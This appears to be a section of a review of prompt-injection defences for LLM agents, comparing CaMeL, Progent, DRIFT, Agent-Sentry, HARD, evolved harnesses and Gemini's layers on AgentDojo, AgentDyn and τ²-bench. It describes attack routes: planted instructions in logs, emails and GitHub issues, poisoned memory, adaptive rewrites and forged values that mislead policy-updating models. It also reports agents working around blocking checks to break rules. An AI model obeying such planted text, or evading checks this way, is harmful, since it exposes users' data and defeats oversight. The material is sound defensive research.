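AgentDojo, released in 2024, has 97 user tasks covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the average task takes 3.5 steps and involves 1.4 applications, and counts only 6 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way. In the other 91, such as paying the December bill, a planner can predict the tool calls from the request.

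A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses few AgentDojo tasks because of this restriction. Ignoring every instruction in outside text also loses few tasks, because the simulated emails and web pages contain hardly any instructions that the agent needs. Real pages often contain such instructions. Li and colleagues give the example of a checkout page that asks the user to log in first.

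CaMeL fails many AgentDojo tasks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with five models on 57 of the tasks. It completed between 26% and 53% of them, while the same models without a defence completed between 63% and 90%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another defence, an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of all 97 tasks and Progent completed 59. Since so few of these tasks need replanning, most of the drop under CaMeL must have other causes, such as the false blocks and faulty plans that Nikolaou and colleagues found. Those problems will also lower its scores on harder tasks.

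### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 and revised it in May. It has 60 user tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Pairing them with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, and the agent has about 33 tools. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and to read at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

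Suppose the agent has to pay more than $500. The bank's tool returns a message that the payment needs a one-time code, which the bank has just emailed to the user. The agent has to find the code in the inbox and enter it. In other tasks, GitHub won't accept the agent's code until the agent fetches someone else's changes, or an invoice arrives only after the agent fills in a form on a website.

With GPT-4o, the results were as follows:

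| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool filtering | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between tool filtering and Progent is a single task, five completed against four.

Either defence can prevent an agent from completing a payment that needs an emailed code. Tool filtering removes the inbox tools at the start because making a payment doesn't appear to require email. Li and colleagues found that the filter usually discarded tools that later became essential. CaMeL's program includes the payment but no step for opening the inbox, and that step can't be added once the program is running.

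Progent and DRIFT can both adjust during a task. Progent uses a language model to update its rules as the agent works, but the model often set the wrong permissions when there were many tools. These mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, plans the calls in advance and uses a model to evaluate departures from the plan. It can therefore let the agent open the inbox, and kept 18 of the undefended agent's 32 successes. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to DRIFT's dependence on its first plan.

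An agent that gets stuck early may never reach the planted text, so its attack success rate can be low partly because it left tasks unfinished. CaMeL's 0% attack success rate is an extreme case, because the agent completed no tasks. By contrast, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in retrieved data, completed 55.0% of the tasks, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded.

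### Other possible causes of the losses

Li and colleagues designed every task to require replanning, so the scores measure performance on such tasks but not how common they are. This choice of tasks almost guaranteed that CaMeL would score near zero.

AgentDyn's tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, with more tools and applications. Length alone makes them harder. Even without a defence, GPT-4o's success rate under attack fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks of more than ten steps. The explanation for Progent's losses is mainly the number of tools, so replanning can't account for everything in the table.

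CaMeL also needs someone to write policies for each set of tools, which takes so much work that Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. A missing policy or a missing step in the program would each make a task fail, and readers can't tell from the score which one was responsible.

Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Without this instruction, agents often stopped to ask when they met something unexpected, such as the one-time code, and the task failed. The instruction makes sense for comparing unattended agents, but it prevents them from consulting the user, which some defences rely on. Progent's rules can refer a blocked call to the user. Chow and colleagues suggest that when Baya discovers a new requirement, it should stop, explain the problem and compile a new plan from the user's updated request. With a user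 available, the defended agents would probably have completed more tasks, but they would also have interrupted the user, which the benchmark doesn't count.

### Newer models

The main results use older models because newer ones have probably met the standard attack text in training. An appendix gives results for eight more models, including these three:

| Model | Attack success rate, no defence | Benign utility, no defence | DRIFT | Progent | Tool filtering | CaMeL |
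|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 71.7% | 28.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 61.7% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |

Compared with their results on GPT-4o, the undefended agents and Progent improved, while DRIFT and tool filtering got worse. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. On the industrial maintenance tasks, however, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. A better planner helps when the plan can be written in advance, but no planner can write a step that depends on an unexpected message it hasn't received.

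With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT cut the number of completed tasks from 43 to 17 but lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. The attack, however, was a fixed text that Li and colleagues concede is weak against recent models. When they adapted attacks to AgentDyn's scenarios, the success rate against the undefended model rose from 0.9% to 3.0%. People who keep trying succeed more often still, as the public competition showed. The utility figures are therefore a more reliable guide to the value of these defences than the attack figures.

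### Later reruns

Two later papers report new runs of AgentDyn. *AutoDojo* has three authors in common with the original study, so the more independent check comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*. All three groups tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The table gives the number of tasks it completed out of 60 when nobody attacked:

| Defence | Li and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
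|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| ROPE | not tested | 26 | 18 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Tool filtering | 4 | not tested | 3 |
| Progent | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| CaMeL | 0 | not tested | 0 |

The large losses therefore don't come from one group's mistake. The undefended agent completed all 28 cases in a separate validation set and CaMeL completed 13, so CaMeL's zero on the main tasks doesn't simply reflect a broken installation.

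ROPE blocks a call when a sensitive argument came from untrusted content instead of from the user, without fixing a plan. It lost two tasks in the run by its developers, Ma and colleagues, and nine in the other run. Its attack success rate was below 5% in both.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a newer open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The agent completed 41 tasks without a defence, 27 with ROPE, 4 with Progent, 1 with tool filtering and none with DRIFT or CaMeL. Attacks succeeded in 91% of cases with Progent and 32% without a defence, which suggests that something was wrong with Progent's setup in that run.

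They also searched for a better defence automatically, by having GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the harness (the code that surrounds the model) and discarding versions that completed too few tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the selected harness completed 28 tasks and cut the attack success rate from 50.4% to 3.0%. Those figures are probably optimistic, since AgentDyn itself guided the search. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a harness tuned on AgentDojo was run on AgentDyn without further tuning. It reached 75.0% utility, and no attacks succeeded. *Environment Steering*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes data-flow rules for each task, also reports gains in both utility and safety on nearly all its tests.

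An agent can thus complete many of AgentDyn's tasks while resisting AgentDyn's attacks. But the only evidence for an evolved harness is test scores, whereas CaMeL's control-flow integrity follows from its design and also covers untested attacks.

### WebArena's programmable tasks

A very different estimate comes from the analysis of WebArena by Piet and colleagues, which Chow and colleagues summarise. It sorts the benchmark's tasks into three classes:

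- In 81% of tasks, an ordinary program can do all the work, as with the headphones under $200.
- In 19%, the program can fix every step in advance, but a model has to interpret some text, for instance to summarise reviews.
- In none does the agent have to take its next steps from untrusted content, as it would if the user asked it to complete every action item in their email.

Baya's results support the claim that these tasks suit fixed plans, and its programs needed a model even less often than the classification implies.

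The figures of 0% for WebArena and 100% for AgentDyn differ partly because they use different definitions of replanning. Piet and colleagues assumed that the planner had a complete, documented interface to each site. Under that assumption, the payment over $500 might not need replanning. If the bank's documentation mentioned the one-time code, the planner could add a branch to find the bank's latest email, extract the code and submit it. It could also add a branch for the GitHub conflict, which is a standard error with two standard remedies. A planner without such documentation would not anticipate either problem.

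Any fixed plan would fail on some other AgentDyn tasks. In one, the user says that John has emailed about updating a GitHub repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. Documentation can't supply the steps, because they exist only in John's email.

Each side's choice of tasks also favours its conclusion. AgentDyn includes only tasks that need replanning. Chow and colleagues excluded tasks with vague requests from their test of Baya, and acknowledge that real requests are often less well defined than benchmark tasks.

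### How much users leave open

Ma and colleagues offer a way to separate these cases. They read each request in the two AgentDojo-style benchmarks and classified it by how much it leaves to outside content:

| Class | Example | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one given here | 17 | 18 |
| Parameter-open | Pay the bill in this file | 36 | 30 |
| Action-open | Do everything on my to-do list at this address | 4 | 12 |
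| Total | | 57 | 60 |

Only the 12 action-open tasks in AgentDyn leave the choice of action to outside content. In the other 48, the user names the action, but the agent must replan when it meets obstacles such as codes, conflicts and missing folders. A fixed plan might handle many of these tasks with better documentation and more branches, though these scores don't show how many.

The classes measure what the user leaves open, not what the agent will encounter. A fully specified request can still fail because a service has moved its data, as in the billing example, and a parameter-open request may need no replanning. For instance, the two-call plan for the December bill works whatever the amount.

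Action-open tasks are also the most vulnerable to attack without a defence. On AgentDojo, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases and 43.3% of fully specified ones, although there were only 24 action-open cases. With Progent or DRIFT, the rate was at most 11% in every class for each of the three main models. Ma and colleagues explain that on many action-open tasks these defences permitted only tools that read data. This restriction stopped the attacker but also prevented the agent from completing the user's task. For example, an agent asked to work through a to-do list could open the list but do nothing on it.

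It is much less clear how common such tasks are in real use. Action-open tasks make up 7% of AgentDojo and 20% of AgentDyn, but these proportions reflect the choices of researchers who wrote the tasks to test agents. Ma and colleagues argue that people typically leave details to the agent, but give no usage data. None of these benchmarks tests debugging, since AgentDyn's GitHub tasks concern managing repositories. The WebArena figures may be the better guide for a company whose agents mostly issue refunds, while a programmer's agent probably faces conditions closer to AgentDyn's.

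### When rule checks raise task success

Fixed rules can also help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. The model is given a document with the airline's rules and has to follow them, but the tools don't enforce them. If the agent cancels a booking against the rules, the cancellation goes through without an error. The agent may then tell the customer that all went well even though the database is wrong. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini.

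Reddy and colleagues added four gates, small programs that check a proposed call against the database before the call runs. One checks whether the airline's rules allow a cancellation, and another blocks any change to the number of passengers. If a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With these gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts per task. A second set of 15 attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks instead of 8%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test. The 95% confidence interval for the GPT-5.2 gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

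About four-fifths of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action. On those tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. When the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, blocking the cancellation can be enough for the agent to succeed. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate checks the database rather than relying on what the customer says.

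This works only if the tools accept forbidden calls, a program can tell from the database and the call whether the rule is broken, and the agent actually attempts violations. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already check most rules, adding a set of gates did not help. The success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that was within the margin of error and came largely from a bug in one of the gates.

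The gates also have to be accurate. In an audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, and this gate produced most of the gain. Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 were wrong. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so new tasks might expose more such errors.

These gates interfere so little with the agent's work because each forbids one known mistake and leaves the rest of the plan open. A tool filter or fixed plan has to list everything the agent will need, while a ban on cancelling certain bookings stays valid however the task develops. Each gate prevents only that one mistake, though, and the agent still has to find an acceptable alternative. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts.

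Dantas and colleagues report a much worse outcome on the original τ-bench. When checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, agents found other ways to break the rules, and in most settings they completed under 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The researchers call this loss the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding comes from a single study and still needs independent replication.

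## Policies that change while the agent works

Xiang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent has to revise both its plan and its policy as it works, because it discovers some of its needs during the task.

### The crash investigation

In one example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing and fix it. At first, the policy lets the agent read the source code and run the tests. The agent then discovers that the crash happens only in production, the live system that customers use, and that the evidence is in `/var/log/myservice/error.log`, which it needs permission to read. The log's contents determine which other files the agent has to read, change or run, so even a policy author who had thought of the log couldn't have listed all the necessary permissions in advance.

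Such logs often quote visitors' requests, so an attacker could plant a line that makes a password file look like the cause of the crash, giving the agent an apparently good reason to open it. Xiang and colleagues call this a security paradox, because untrusted content can influence the policy that is supposed to contain it. A defence therefore has to tell legitimate policy updates from malicious ones.

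One proposed architecture divides the work among four components. An orchestrator, usually a language model, writes a plan and a policy from the user's request. An approver reviews both. An executor turns the plan into tool calls, and an enforcer checks each call against the policy. Results and refusals go back to the orchestrator, which may then propose a new plan and policy for review. CaMeL has no such return path. Systems with one differ mainly in who approves an update and what information the approver receives.

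### Narrowing and expanding Progent's rules

In the Progent example, the rule that limited Slack messages to "alice" didn't exist at the start. The first policy permitted only a search for the email that listed the user's tasks. A language model proposed the other rules as the agent learned more:

1. The email asked for a summary and a Slack post, so the model proposed letting the agent read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages.
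2. The lookup returned "alice", so the model proposed limiting Slack messages to that name.
3. The recent emails contained the attacker's instruction to forward the inbox. A model that followed it would propose permitting `send_email`.

A solver compares each proposal with the current policy. Let A(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* permits. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

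A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

The second proposal passes this test, but the first and third need approval because they would permit new calls. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Xiang and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Progent for giving unrestricted outside text to the model that updates the rules. That model still reads the text, but the solver prevents it from adding a permission without approval. The solver can't detect when the model narrows a permission wrongly. If someone has approved Slack messages to anybody, a forged lookup result could make the model limit them to an attacker's name. The solver would accept this change because it adds no permissions.

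When a policy can expand during a task, its protection depends on the approver. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The rate fell to 2.5% when Progent kept its first policy throughout the task, and to 1.0% when it updated the policy and approved every expansion automatically. Automatic approval removes the protection of monotonic confinement, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules.

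No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. The researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who, for example, would never let the agent send money to an unrestricted recipient. Real users may be less careful. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. But few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan, and the researchers had permitted non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start. In the crash investigation, the log and any other file outside the source code could each need approval.

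### DRIFT's validator

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, treat updates differently according to the kind of action. A planning model first writes a short sequence of tool calls from the user's request, with a checklist for each call's arguments. If the agent proposes a call outside that sequence, a validator checks which of three categories the tool belongs to:

- **Read:** the tool only retrieves data. The call goes ahead.
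- **Write:** the tool changes data. A model judges whether the call fits the user's request.
- **Execute:** the tool affects a third party, for instance by sending an email. A model makes the same judgement.

If the model approves a call, DRIFT adds it to the plan. Otherwise, it prompts the user, which the researchers counted as a refusal in their tests. Another model checks tool results for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and ordinary software removes them before they enter the agent's memory.

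Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Plan, validator and filter | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Letting DRIFT's validator update the plan recovered about three quarters of the utility lost to the fixed plan, but more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding the filter brought that rate below its level under the fixed plan. Task success fell sharply on tasks of three or more steps when the plan was fixed, but stayed stable when it could be updated. On AgentDyn's longer tasks, however, DRIFT lost much more utility even with updates.

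DRIFT would let the crash investigator read the production log immediately and would have a model judge each unplanned edit. This assumes that reading is harmless, but a file can contain secrets that a later, permitted call sends out, and anything the agent reads can contain an injection. A web page request can also carry data in its address, as the `ping` command leaked keys through a lookup.

The model's judgement is another weak point. Xiang and colleagues think attackers who know the design may mislead the model even after the filter has removed suspicious text. Li and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, which raised the attack success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. However, both attacks were designed to get past the filter rather than the validator.

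### Judges and validators with restricted input

In the billing example, the orchestrator has to replace `/v1/invoices` with `/v2/invoices/search`. An ordinary program can detect that the address has changed, but it can't judge whether the new address is relevant to the task or adds a risky source of data. A model could judge that, but if it reads the documentation that suggested the change, an injection there could cause it to approve the change.

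Xiang and colleagues would therefore give the judge only a structured record of the agent's steps and the proposed change, and ask it one narrow question. An attacker who controls the documentation could no longer address arguments to the judge. The attacker might still choose some values in the record, such as the new address, so the software would need to restrict their length and format. The judge would also have less evidence to tell a genuine address from a forged one. The paper reports no tests of this proposal.

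Xiang and colleagues also propose separating the recognition of an instruction from the decision to follow it. The model first repeats every instruction it intends to follow, and software finds the source of each by matching the words. The system can then block instructions from outside sources, ask the user about them, or have a judge assess them in structured form. Before opening a source, the agent can also predict whether it should contain instructions, as a software library's "get started" page probably should and a product review shouldn't. The method works only if the model reports its intentions faithfully. Xiang and colleagues expect that to be easier to train than a reliable habit of ignoring malicious instructions.

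A model can also write a checking program for a particular step. Suppose the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its website. The program might accept only a number from the revenue cell of a table with "Q4" in its heading. An instruction hidden in a paragraph would have no effect, because the program ignores paragraphs. But the model has to anticipate how the page is laid out, and the program can't detect a false number in the right cell. The crash log would be much harder to check this way, because the important line could take almost any form.

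### When a person has to decide

Some updates remain uncertain however good the judge is. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, a developer asks a coding agent to look into a newly reported GitHub issue and propose a fix. One of the issue's steps for reproducing the bug is a command of the form `curl ... | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. The step is relevant because the agent needs to reproduce the bug, but the script might steal keys or alter the project's code.

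A perfect model might recognise a malicious script if it could inspect it first, but it couldn't tell from the request how much risk the developer would accept from a stranger's code, or whether reproducing the bug matters more than a company rule against running such code. The developer hasn't decided either question yet. A request to summarise "urgent" emails has the same problem, because "urgent" could mean a deadline within 24 hours or a particular label.

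Xiang and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity a more fundamental reason to involve people than the danger of an action. A person can settle what the agent is allowed to do, but that doesn't make the script safe, and human developers also run such commands without checking them. To keep interruptions rare, the researchers suggest that the agent ask questions at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant would. This should work well for the meaning of "urgent", but less well for a script that nobody involved has seen.

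### Rules learned from past runs

Many agents do the same few kinds of work every day, so their earlier runs can show what normal behaviour looks like. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use such runs to set limits without anyone writing a policy. Their system records where each argument of a tool call came from and then applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments with earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
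2. A list of values from earlier runs, such as recipients and account numbers, allows the call if the sensitive values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It receives the user's request, the proposed call and short excerpts of the relevant outside text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection makes it try to email Lily White, a legitimate recipient in other tasks. A fixed list of allowed recipients would have to include her, so it would allow the email. Agent-Sentry refers the call to the language model because her address came from untrusted content. The model blocks the call because the user didn't ask for an email.

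Sequeira and Iqbal tested two versions of the first check, a trained classifier and a simpler set of rules extracted from past runs. They learned normal behaviour either from a large collection of generated tasks or from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each result below gives the share of legitimate runs allowed, followed by the share of attacks blocked:

| Learned from | Tested on | Trained classifier | Simpler rules |
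|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | Other runs in the same collection | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Generated tasks | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | not reported | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The paper's headline result is in the last row, where the system was tested on runs it had already learned from. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained classifier wrongly blocked 35.6% of legitimate runs, up from 3.6%. Sequeira and Iqbal partly blame the benchmarks. They expect real users to leave details such as the recipient and amount to an outside file less often than the benchmarks' users do. But open-ended tasks typically leave details for the agent to discover.

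Attack blocking held up much better, although the attacks were more familiar to the system than the tasks were. The generated collection reuses the attackers' goals from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so the system had already learned from attacks with the same aims. In a further test, the system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks under each of three different wordings.

An attacker who imitates normal behaviour would be harder to stop. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their language model may not detect a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number. The system also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from, with some checks by other software. The version with simpler rules allows a call when none of its rules applies, so it doesn't fail safe. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show whether a wrongly blocked agent would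 have found another way to finish its task.

### Rules revised after failures

Other systems start with an imperfect defence and repair it after each successful attack. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HARD. HARD runs an agent against practice attacks, collects the failures, and uses a model to choose a fix for each one. If the harmful tool call has a recognisable pattern, another model writes a gate rule that blocks such calls. Otherwise, HARD revises the written guidance in the agent's instructions. The models are instructed to write general rules rather than memorise particular cases.

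The researchers then tested the result on attacks they had held back. The table gives attack success rates:

| Attack | No HARD | Gate rules only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
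| Harmful request, rewritten after each attempt | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Harmful request, spread over several turns | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the combined version, such as 6.7% for poisoned memory, but the pattern is the same. Much of the improvement came from the guidance, which the agent's model can ignore. Software outside the model enforces only the gate rules, which on their own made almost no difference to indirect prompt injection.

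The held-back attacks in the first four rows belonged to the same categories as the practice attacks. HARD helped much less against an attacker who kept rewriting the request. That attacker's success rate fell only from 36.1% to 26.5%. Ruan and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker who plants text in a web page or email.

HARD had little effect on ordinary tasks, but it could make the agent less useful during an attack. Under indirect prompt injection, the agent completed 24.2% of users' tasks without HARD and 17.8% with it. In a separate comparison on poisoned memory, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the revisions. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%, but testing only harmless tasks would not have revealed this drop, because the agent still completed 94.9% of them.

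Wang and colleagues searched for a better harness, building only on versions that kept at least 80% of the original's successes on each measure of utility. They also rewrote the planted text until it beat a good defence while the user's task still succeeded, and these stronger attacks helped guide the search for defences. Among versions at least as useful as the one they selected, the most secure let through 17 of 560 attacks when the search used the new attacks and 146 when it didn't.

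The selected harness also worked with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that had played no part in the search. It cut the attack success rate from 32.1% to 0.9%, while the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 41 to 39 out of 60. But this test still used AgentDyn's tasks and attacks. In a separate search on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of harmful behaviour, the best version reduced the rate only from 82.6% to 62.0%.

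### Gemini's layered defences

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a product that combines fixed rules with model judgement. In its example, a user with a $389 electricity bill asks Gemini to look through the utility company's website and past statements to find out why it was so high. Several layers of protection apply as Gemini works:

- **Isolation:** By default, Gemini browses and runs code inside a small virtual machine in Google's cloud.
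- **Content and links:** Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages for injections before the planning model reads them. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which links Gemini can open or send data to.
- **Commands and files:** A component called Policy Guardian inspects shell commands, file edits and any scripts they refer to. Fixed rules quickly pass routine operations, and a model judges ambiguous or risky ones against the user's request and the history of the session.
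- **Actions on websites and in apps:** The Action Safety Agent compares a proposed change with the original request and the steps so far. It asks the user to confirm actions with a high impact, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site or tool.
- **Sign-in:** Gemini hands the browser to the user at login pages.

Gemini finds that a heat pump has been starting at about 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive. It can do this, compare tariffs and draft a message to the company without asking the user. If the user then wants to switch to a cheaper tariff, Gemini hands them the browser to log in.

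This arrangement lets the investigation take an unexpected direction without anyone listing the permitted files and commands in advance. Policy Guardian can also respond to a risky command with feedback, so that Gemini tries something safer instead of stopping. But its judge receives much more information than the restricted judge Xiang and colleagues propose, including scripts and session history, which may contain material an attacker has influenced. Google designed each layer assuming another might miss something, and had its own security teams attack the whole system. Google gives no attack success or false-block rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the combination works.

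### Probabilistic checks and the cost of an attack

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* agrees that agents need policies that change with the task, but objects to using a model as the reference monitor or to write the policy. A conventional monitor follows fixed rules, and where security relies on cryptography, the chance of failure has a known bound. A model has no specification of which actions it will allow after a given history, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the intended policy. Adding a guard model may not solve the problem, because attackers can develop separate attacks on the agent and the guard and then combine them.

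The paper compares an agent that picks up new instructions with a web page that loads new scripts. A browser can accept new scripts safely because the website's owner specifies where they may come from and the browser limits what they can do. For an agent, the source of an instruction is much harder to establish, and the user often leaves the agent to find the instructions it needs.

Xiang and colleagues concede that using a model as the checker rules out a complete formal guarantee. They argue that a general-purpose agent should instead aim to stay useful while making low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed, so that an attacker needs substantial knowledge and investment rather than one planted sentence. They point out that human assistants also sometimes fall for phishing emails, but wouldn't obey an obviously malicious instruction in an unrelated social media post.

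The comparison with human assistants leaves out how easily an attack on software can spread. An attacker who spends weeks deceiving one human assistant has to start again with the next, but text that deceives one copy of an agent may work on every copy. Wang and colleagues tested 82 of their evolved attacks on four other versions of the defence, and 43 achieved the attacker's goal against all four. Those versions may have shared weaknesses, but the result suggests that making the first attack difficult to develop doesn't always protect the next target.

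Making attacks harder is therefore a reasonable aim when a mistake would do limited damage, but a weak basis for letting an agent release customer data or deploy code. Fixed rules can govern those actions while a model handles the rest. In Progent, for example, no update to a task's policy can permit a call that a permanent rule forbids. A company could permanently forbid the crash investigator from deploying code or sending data outside the company, and let a model decide which logs and source files it may open. If an injection misdirected the model, the agent might read the wrong file or write a bad patch, but it couldn't deploy the patch unless the rule failed to block some way of doing so.
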